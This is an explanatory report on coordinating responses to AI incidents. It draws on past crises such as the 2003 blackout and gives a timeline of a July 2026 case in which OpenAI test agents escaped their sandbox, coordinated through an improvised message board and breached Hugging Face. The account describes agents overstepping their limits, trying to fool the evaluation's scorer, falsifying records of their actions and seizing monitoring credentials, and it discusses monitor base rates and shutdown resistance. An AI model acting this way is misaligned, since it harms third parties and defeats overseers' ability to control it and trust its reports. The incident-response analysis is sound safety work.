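# Lessons from fast-moving crises for coordinating the response to an AI incident

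## What an AI incident is and what past crises can teach about one

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system does harm or comes close to it, whether through attack, misuse or malfunction. Planners worry most about incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, operate software tools and may run for hours with little supervision. Agents work at machine speed, so the damage can be well advanced before the people responsible for the agent have spoken to each other. The outcome then depends on how soon someone notices, who has the right to stop the system, how the responders reach one another and whether they can trust the information they have. Stock markets, company networks, health services and electricity grids have been through crises that moved faster than the institutions in charge could respond, and official investigators have reconstructed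 several of them in detail. Until 2026, planners for AI incidents had almost no experience to draw on besides these reconstructions.

### Control incidents, near-misses and cyberattacks

The most exact definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST, the signals-intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It uses the term "super intelligence" where most of the literature uses "AI". It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, either to define the task or to maintain human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not harm anyone outside. A near-miss is an occurrence that caused no control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable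 or imminent risk of one. For example, if an agent finds an unguarded route out of its test environment and leaves it alone, the operator has had a near-miss. Going through the route would be a control incident, even if the agent broke nothing on the other side.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action, which separates a control incident from an ordinary cyberattack, where an outsider directs events. If an attacker plants hostile text where an agent will read it and the agent obeys (a prompt injection), the agencies count the action as instructed. NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information, and a control incident by its source, an AI system. One event can be both. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was a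 control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Control incidents can also occur without hacking, for instance when an AI system makes unauthorised payments or moves physical machinery.

The definition is hard to apply early in an incident because it depends on whether someone instructed the action. Attribution, the work of establishing who or what caused an incident, tends to finish late. The victim of a break-in sees much the same traces whether or not the action was instructed, and has to act before knowing which kind of event it is.

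Related terms differ in scope. When NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent", which would leave out an agent that disables its monitor inside a sealed test. The fuller definition rightly includes that agent, since a breach without consequences is the least damaging warning an operator will get. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, divided the field into incidents with AI as the object (attacks on it) and incidents with AI as the subject (harm from its misuse or malfunction). Control incidents belong to the second group but exclude deliberate misuse. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves the much narrower term "loss of control" for systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

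A control incident may therefore range from a nuisance to a catastrophe. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own severity scores and list severity scoring as an area for future work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

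### Who would respond

The model's developer usually knows the most about an incident. It has the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, and it can end the run, revoke the agent's credentials or withdraw the model from service. It cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). If a customer runs the agent, the customer has part of the record and some of the controls. NIST gathered more than 400 people in May 2026 to discuss these issues, and its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work to be done.

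The cloud provider, which rents out the computers, sees different information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines its capacity to verify customers' identities, keep records, track the use of computing power and broadly classify the kind of work being run. So a provider may know who is paying and how much computing power they are using without knowing what an agent is doing with it. The provider can switch the machines off, but that also stops whatever else the customer runs on them.

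An affected third party, such as a company whose network an agent has entered, often cannot tell that the intruder is an AI agent, or whose agent it is. It can block access and disconnect its own equipment, but it cannot stop the agent itself. The US agencies advise developers to give outsiders a way to report incidents, but Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The objection has some force, because the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and they are voluntary, as Johnson (2026) noted in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

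National agencies know mostly what companies tell them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a Chatham House study, found that regulators rely on developers' reports or voluntary access, and lack the expertise, computing resources and legal authority to check for themselves. Some reporting is now compulsory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) lists deadlines of 24 hours in California where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York for safety incidents. It also lists the deadlines in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. An agency can warn other possible victims, which no single company is well placed to do, but its power to halt a private system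 is far less settled.

Foreign governments can act on data centres and networks in their own territory, but they depend on a foreign developer or its government to learn what is happening inside that developer. Their domestic emergency systems may be quite elaborate. China's 2025 national emergency plan, as Zhang and colleagues describe, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's technical standards body has also applied its four-phase emergency system (prevention, early warning, response and recovery) to AI. But according to Wilkinson and colleagues, China's rivalry with the United States has stalled talks on global AI governance.

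No one on this list has authority over all the others, as Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The developer knows the most about the incident but has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the agencies that could warn everyone else learn about it later.

### The response delay

The time that all this takes has four parts:

T = t(detect) + t(recognise) + t(decide) + t(act)

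The response delay, T, is the sum of the times taken by each step in the response. The first term, detection latency, runs from the start of the harmful activity to the first alert that reaches a person. The next step is recognition, which means understanding what kind of event the alert signals. Then someone with the authority must decide on a measure, and someone with access must carry it out.

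If harm doubles every d hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a delay of T hours. If d is 6 hours, a response that takes 24 hours lets the harm double four times, to 16 times its starting size, while one that takes 12 hours lets it double twice, to 4 times. Saving 12 hours therefore cuts the final harm to a quarter. In general, saving s hours multiplies the final harm by 2^(−s/d), whichever of the four terms the hours come from. A company that spends heavily on monitoring wastes much of that money if it then waits half a day for a committee to meet.

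If harm doubles every six hours, it grows 16-fold in 24 hours and 4,096-fold in 72. Companies may report before the legal deadlines, but a regulator that first hears of an incident on the third day is too late to help contain it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warned a NIST workshop in its slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that a duty to report does not substitute for the capability to respond.

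Real harm stops doubling and levels off when the targets run out, and some harm happens all at once, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database. The formula also assumes that the final action works. The four terms also affect one another, because responders who put too little effort into recognition will decide faster and stop more systems that were doing nothing wrong.

Some damage cannot be undone after a certain point. Call the time until that point L. If the total delay T is longer than L, the responders will be too late however well they perform. Suppose (the figures are invented) that L is three hours, and that detection takes one hour, recognition two, decision four and action one. The delay is eight hours. Instant detection alone would cut it to seven hours, and an instant decision alone would cut it to four, which is still too long. A rule that stops the system as soon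 as the alert sounds removes recognition and decision and leaves two hours, which is short enough. But somebody must have written that rule, connected it and settled the right to use it before the incident began, because doing so during the incident would use up part of the three hours. Other remedies, such as backups that lengthen L or restrictions on what the agent can reach, must be in place beforehand for the same reason. Gruetzemacher expects some AI incidents to move faster than human decision cycles and recommends installing automatic circuit breakers in advance for those that arise by accident.

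### What past crises can show

Most of the evidence on these delays comes from four kinds of crisis. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The crash was a test of circuit breakers, which are rules that halt activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit. NotPetya, destructive malware that spread in June 2017 from a Ukrainian accounting program into multinational companies, is relevant to communication because it knocked out the systems that some of their staff needed to organise a response. The first weeks of COVID-19 show what it takes to declare an emergency on incomplete facts. They ran from the reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of December 2019 to the World Health Organization's declaration of an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Grid failures provide evidence on detection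 and on load shedding, which is deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. In the North American blackout of August 2003, for example, an Ohio utility's alarms failed without its operators knowing.

A well-documented case can prove that a particular failure is possible in a competent organisation, show how long it took, and reveal a mechanism that nobody had listed. A handful of cases cannot show how often such failures happen. Inquiries follow disasters, while an operator who catches the same fault in five minutes produces no report, so the record has few examples of unclear authority or broken telephones doing no harm. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crisis-driven governance works best when it builds on existing institutions. They base this on three crises chosen for their contrasts, and describe their work as "not a comprehensive crisis audit".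 The conclusion is plausible, but three cases give it only limited support.

Hindsight also makes past crises harder to learn from, because an investigator reading the log knows which alarm mattered and the operator on duty did not. Reforms made after a disaster are rarely tested by a similar one, so years without another disaster may mean that the reforms work or only that they have not been tested.

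Sometimes the crisis that planners prepared for does come, but differs from what they expected in a crucial way. In *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, Shostack and Dykstra (2024) recall that pandemic planners assumed contagious people would have symptoms, such as fever or cough, that airport screening could detect, but people without symptoms could also spread COVID-19.

Several of these assumptions may not hold for AI. An AI agent can read an error message and try something else, whereas the NotPetya malware did not change its methods when defenders reacted, and a biological virus mutates without regard to the response. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, such as several systems driving one another into a spiral, breaking the connection ends the problem. In an adversarial case, the system works against the response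 and may leave dormant copies that start up once restrictions are lifted, so responders have to eliminate the threat before they restore service. The adversarial case is a scenario based on laboratory signs of deception and resistance to shutdown. A more ordinary problem is that current models already run across multiple data centres, so there is no one machine to unplug, as an article in Vox explains. Copies may also be in several countries, under different laws.

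There may also be less time to prepare. Shostack and Dykstra estimate that the world had three months of warning as COVID-19 emerged, and say that a cyber event might come with no such warning. Mengesha adds that nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness built their arrangements over decades, largely by learning from failures, and that there may not be time to learn this way with AI. Other differences make recovery easier, because computers can be repaired in ways that patients can't. Software makers can send a fix to millions of machines, and after an attack wiped 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, the machines could be reinstalled.

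### Prevention or response

Mengesha argues that AI governance has concentrated on prevention and neglected what happens when prevention fails. Leading developers publish policies that commit them to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to withhold release if safeguards are missing. But developers, cloud providers and governments have largely not settled what they would do together after a failure. Mengesha gives an economic explanation, which is that standby capacity benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so each party waits for the others to pay. To remedy this, Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans.

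Others had reached similar conclusions. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) urged the US government to borrow from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, and Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. In joint guidance announced by CISA (2026) in May and quoted by TinyFish, security agencies from five countries tell organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

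The claim of neglect is based on a judgment about the field, not a count of money or staff, and it is already slightly out of date. Eight of the ten practices that the US agencies published in October 2026 concern detection and what follows it, although the practices are still only advice.

The case for putting prevention first is that some harms leave no chance to respond. Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and response to fire escapes, and say they are more interested in the codes. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three options for countering a system that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet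 shutdown and the release of specialised AI tools to fight it. The first two would disrupt services on which ordinary life depends.

Mengesha concedes that prevention dominates the calculation for existential risk. The disagreement is over where additional effort should go, and the likelihood of a breach across many deployments justifies some investment in response. If 100 agent deployments each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 63 per cent. Whether preparation then helps depends on how T compares with L. If there is a day between the breach and lasting damage, rehearsed responders with clear authority can use that day. If there are only seconds, only an automatic stop or a restriction already in force will work, and there is little difference between preventing an incident and responding to one.

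## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had given the agents no direct internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

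OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the times of many events to the minute, in UTC. It is the main source for what the company's staff knew and did, and for much of the incident it is the only source. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that studied the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises, looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Most of the important decisions came before or after those dates, so the account of them relies on what OpenAI reported.

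### Early signs and the restart of 7 July

OpenAI ran an internal server from which the agents could install software without going online. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on this server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a vulnerability in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time. This already met the US agencies' definition of a control incident.

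On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue. The agents had gained administrator rights over the server at 20:15 UTC on 26 June, but the responders did not discover this for another week.

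Responders discovered the compromise because the volume of agent activity made the server unavailable late on 4 July. While recovering it on 5 July, they found an unauthorised account and other signs that the server had been compromised at administrator level. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later. OpenAI blocked the vulnerability it had found, reported it to the server software's maker the same day, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

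The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident did not know the board existed or understand what communication between the agents meant. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, no more than about a day after the restart, agents reached the internet again by exploiting a different vulnerability. They had a new message board that afternoon.

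### The weekend at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them for the other agents. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Saturday, agents obtained secret data from one of Hugging Face's production servers, and at 16:07 they ran their own commands on a production server. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By the end of the incident, they had run code on 41 servers, used stolen credentials to access limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

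About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack, according to METR and Redwood findings reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The attacking agents' main aim was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions.

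Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to sort security signals, and the connection between several signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week", which means Monday 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put the detection on Saturday 11 July, because the last recorded agent action came at 14:14 UTC on the Monday, after the security team had cut network access.

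Both dates can be right if the monitoring picked up the intrusion on Saturday and a person understood it on Monday. The company's later technical timeline makes this plausible. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of the security system produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get enough priority. So the gap between the first signal and human action was probably as long as two days, although this length is inferred from dates that do not quite agree.

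The weekend also seems to have mattered, since Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages the person on duty within minutes on any day of the week. Faster paging could have stopped the agents from downloading the source code. They did so at about 00:50 UTC on Monday, nearly 33 hours (L for the source code) after they first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. Their last recorded action came about 46 hours (T) after those first commands. Cutting their access on Sunday evening would have kept the code private, but it would have been too late to protect many of the credentials.

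A person watching the alerts would still have had a hard job. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions, most of which led nowhere. Its engineers, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describe having to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. They reconstructed the attack with an AI model on their own machines after commercially hosted models refused to help.

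By the time Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and notified law enforcement. It described the intruder as an autonomous agent system and said it did not know which model the system used.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI's agents had turned back to its internal systems.

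The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the software server. It was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert, and the agents gained much more access in the meantime. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine underneath their test environment, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account on the software server. They also took over parts of the evaluation's own infrastructure.

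In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that served the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI realised from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's account of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face added that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

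OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July and acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the two teams made contact. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out at the time that the admission left out how long the agents had had access.

Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July staff had locked the weights and reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had only just identified. A company that believes it has switched a model off may therefore still have a copy running.

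### The delays

The intervals below follow from the times and dates in the two companies' accounts.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator rights over the software server (26 June, 20:15) | OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July, 19:50) | almost 9 days |
| Rebuilt server comes online (6 July, 01:16) | Agents regain internet access (8 July, 00:06) | 46 hours 50 minutes |
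| Agents regain internet access (8 July, 00:06) | Alert reaches OpenAI (19 July, 12:03) | about 11.5 days |
| Agents first obtain secrets from Hugging Face (11 July, 04:38) | Last recorded agent action there (13 July, 14:14) | 57 hours 36 minutes |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach (16 July) | OpenAI makes the link (20 July) | 4 days |
| Alert reaches OpenAI (19 July, 12:03) | First evaluation runs stop (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
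| First evaluation runs stop (19 July) | All training and use of the model stop (25 July) | about 6 days |

The detection latency depends on which event counts as the start of the harmful activity. Measured from 8 July, detection took 11.5 days, far longer than the 5.6 hours that recognition, decision and action took together. But agents first reached the internet without permission in May, and a team at OpenAI noticed at about the same time. Measured from then, detection was quick, and the company took nearly eight weeks to understand what it was dealing with. Better monitoring would have shortened the 11.5-day delay in detection much more than the delay in understanding.

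All three of OpenAI's alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came at a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing, and three alerts are too few to prove a pattern. But an agent works just as fast at weekends, so a rota built around office hours predictably gives it more time before anyone responds.

### Where the response failed

OpenAI already had the means to detect the July breach, but did not use them on the evaluations involved. Its monitors read an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI also used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding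 the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so a good result on the same incident is weak evidence that they would detect the next one.

The responders of 27 June failed to recognize the incident even though the facts were available. They correctly traced the scanning to the evaluation behind it, but advised letting it continue. The technical report does not give their reasoning, but finding the source may have reassured them. A test of hacking ability is bound to set off security alerts, so an alert traced to such a test is easy to treat as explained. This one was serious because the agents were acting outside the limits of the test.

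On 17 July, OpenAI had another chance to recognise that its own agents might be responsible. Hugging Face's disclosure described a swarm of autonomous agents, apparently built on a security-research framework and working from short-lived test environments. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had found that its own agents had taken over a server during a security evaluation. Searching its outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face might have shown whether they were involved, but OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible fellow victim.

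OpenAI let the run continue on 27 June and restarted evaluations on 7 July. Pausing would have delayed some research, while carrying on put other companies at risk, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the on-call staff had a rule for weighing the two. A pause on 27 June might not have prevented the breach, however. OpenAI stopped the agents' access on 5 July, but they found another way out two days after the rebuilt server came online. Repairing the known weakness and restoring service is sensible when an intruder has gone, but these agents were due to start work again on the same server. A pause would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out what the agents were trying to do.

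One OpenAI team had seen the message board in late May and the on-call responders saw it on 27 June, but the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about it. This failure of communication made the July decisions worse than they had to be. By contrast, OpenAI told the software's maker about the first vulnerability within a day of finding the compromise. Security teams have an established practice for reporting flaws to vendors, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for reporting that agents were organising among themselves.

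Communication between the companies also depended on chance. OpenAI had its agents' files and Hugging Face had traces of the servers they used, but neither company looked for the other's evidence until OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked. For a week after cutting the agents off, Hugging Face had to plan for an unknown attacker who might come back. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected its agents to the attack, and told the public the next day.

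### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour (models acting against their developers' intentions) to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will grade events by severity and set a required response for each grade. Events that trigger escalation will include circumvention of another company's security, as well as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had occurred by late May.

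On 27 June the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since connected its reasoning monitors to a system that is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. The most definite change is that OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

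If this rule had covered the alert of 12:03 on 19 July, the pause would have been due by 12:33, or by 13:03 if the page had taken half an hour. Either time is well before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. The comparison slightly overstates the rule's benefit, because OpenAI wrote the rule for alerts from its reasoning monitors and the alert of 19 July came from a different security tool.

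It is harder to judge how the new rule would have affected the response on 27 June, because that depends on what responders count as a false positive. The alert was accurate, and they knew which evaluation had caused it. If responders can dismiss an alert because it comes from their own test, the new rule would have let the run continue, as the old practice did. The severity grades could prevent this by requiring a pause whenever agents act outside their test, whatever the explanation.

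OpenAI also promises to settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. The decision to approve a restart is directly relevant to the events of 7 July. In August the company listed these decisions without saying which people or teams would make them. It was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent, and a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page.

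### How plain the warnings were

OpenAI's explanation is that the behaviour was new. Agents acting together did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents, and recognising the problem took knowledge from several specialist teams. The agents also exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible test questions, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. Its technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says they "should" have.

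Critics think OpenAI had clear warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Forlini judged its monitoring inadequate, and the security specialist Jake Williams, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the escape a control failure because the agents were never fully contained. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". A coalition of 15 states made a similar complaint, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. "Complete lack" overstates the case, because OpenAI's tools raised alerts and its staff investigated them.

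Some warnings were clearer than others. One agent's note asking for a missing file was easy to overlook among a very large number of training runs, and it looks more ominous in hindsight than it was. The response to the 27 June alert is harder to excuse, because the responders understood where the activity came from and how the agents were moving through the network. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents under test had taken over one of its servers, and it could already see that they might try again. Its explanation accounts least well for the decision to restart two days later.

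California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested experimental technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The suit also cites earlier failures to keep models inside their test environments (Slashdot, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control*, 2026, citing CNBC), and Bonta described the breach as one of "80 known incidents". California wants a court to order changes at the company (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging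 Face hack*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it is working on misaligned model activity and that the case singles it out for a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Those announcements came too late to have warned OpenAI, so they do little to show whether the July breach was foreseeable. What OpenAI's own staff saw between late May and 5 July is better evidence on that question.

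## Noticing that something is wrong

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders received an accurate alert but misjudged it. The operators of Ohio's electricity grid received no alerts on the afternoon of 14 August 2003 because their alarm software had stopped working, and they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The blackout that followed affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario, and parts of the US had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) uses computer logs, interviews and transcripts of telephone calls to reconstruct, almost minute by minute, what the operators in each control room knew that afternoon.

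### The blackout of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, relied on software to warn its operators when a line failed or a measurement crossed a limit. Shortly after 14:14 local time, this software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no separate alarm to report that the software had failed. The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate data, so the operators could still have seen what was happening by checking their displays one at a time, if they had known they needed to.

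At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. The software, still stalled, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's IT staff received a page for each failure and set to work without telling the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, checked that all its processes were running and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen.

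The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional coordinator, was supposed to provide a second check on the grid. It had a computer model that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes, and a program that used the estimate to test what would happen if another line failed. Soon after 12:15 the model gave a bad result. An analyst switched off its automatic trigger to look for the cause, corrected the error, forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed the mistake at about 14:40, but by then the model was failing for another reason. A line in southern Ohio had gone out of service at 14:02, and the model still included it as a working line. MISO did not get a good analysis until 15:41.

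In the meantime, FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each had touched a tree that the company had let grow too tall, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Smaller lines began to fail at 15:39. At 16:05:57, just under two hours after the alarms stopped, the overloaded Sammis-Star line switched itself off. The failure then spread out of control and broke up the grid across the region within about six minutes.

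The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, and less than 3 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts affected. The deadline is less certain than the amount, because the task force also cautioned that by 15:46 even a large cut may have come too late. A smaller cut would have been enough earlier. In the investigators' model, shedding between 500 and 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service.

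The point of no return (L) therefore came 40 to 60 minutes after the loss of the first line. FirstEnergy's operators spent 36 of those minutes unaware that their computers were misleading them. At 15:42 one of them told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick". The operators then had 4 to 24 minutes to decide and act, and the company had no automatic load shedding and could disconnect few customers remotely. It never declared an emergency. A working alarm at 15:05 would have given the operators the full 40 to 60 minutes, although they had never trained on a simulator for an emergency and might not have used the time well.

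### Why it took so long to notice

A quiet alarm panel looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has failed. Engineers usually deal with this by sending a test signal at fixed intervals (a heartbeat) and raising an alarm if it doesn't arrive. The signal has to go all the way to a person. FirstEnergy's IT staff ran a check after their restart, but it covered only the server. If they had asked the operators whether alarms were coming through, they could have discovered the fault at 15:08, three minutes after the first line failed.

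Different people also held different parts of the evidence and did not pool them. The IT staff knew that two servers had failed. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, had records of a line shared with FirstEnergy switching off and on again. MISO received signals that circuit breakers had opened in FirstEnergy's area, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals. MISO did not learn until that evening that the first line had failed at 15:05. Even inside FirstEnergy, one operator worked across the hall from the others, each operator kept a separate handwritten log, and the company had no set procedure for briefing the next shift.

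Some of this evidence reached the control room by telephone, and the operators explained it away. AEP called at 14:32 about the shared line, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment and got the same response. A minute later, AEP decided to treat part of its evidence as a "fluke". From 15:35 calls came in quick succession, including three from the Perry nuclear plant, whose operator reported voltage spikes and finally warned that the plant was about to disconnect. One FirstEnergy operator thought it must be "somebody else's problem". As late as 15:56, when a second regional coordinator called about the Sammis-Star line, FirstEnergy's staff still thought that AEP had lost something major.

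The operators' reasoning would have been sound if their alarms had been working, because a caller who reports a fault that a reliable instrument does not show is probably mistaken. But repeated reports from different places are also evidence that the instrument may be faulty, and nobody at FirstEnergy tested the alarms until 15:42. Staff knew the alarm software had failed before, so they should have doubted it sooner.

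Even with working instruments, the response could be slow. At 15:35 AEP saw that the shared line was overloaded and asked for a 350-megawatt cut in power transfers. Most such requests are for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the people handling this one tried to confirm why AEP needed so much. The line failed for good six minutes later. The investigators found that the cut would have done little anyway, but the episode shows that an unusual warning can prompt more checking than a routine one.

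### Too many alarms

FirstEnergy's operators had too few alarms, but a company that monitors AI agents is more likely to have too many, because harmful runs are rare and even a good monitor flags some harmless ones by mistake.

Suppose that a developer runs a million agents a day and that 10 of the runs are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It therefore raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.1 per cent of 999,990). In general, the probability that an alert is true is

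P(harmful | alert) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of runs that are harmful (the base rate), s is the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Here the answer is 9/1,009, or about 0.9 per cent. If a person needs ten minutes to check an alert, a day's alerts take 168 hours, which is 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Those people will also learn, correctly, that almost every alert is false. Someone who dismissed all of them unread would be right 99 per cent of the time and would miss every harmful run.

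Catching more of the harmful runs barely helps. A monitor that caught all 10 would still raise 1,000 false alerts along with the 10 true ones. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, would leave 9 true alerts among about 100 false ones.

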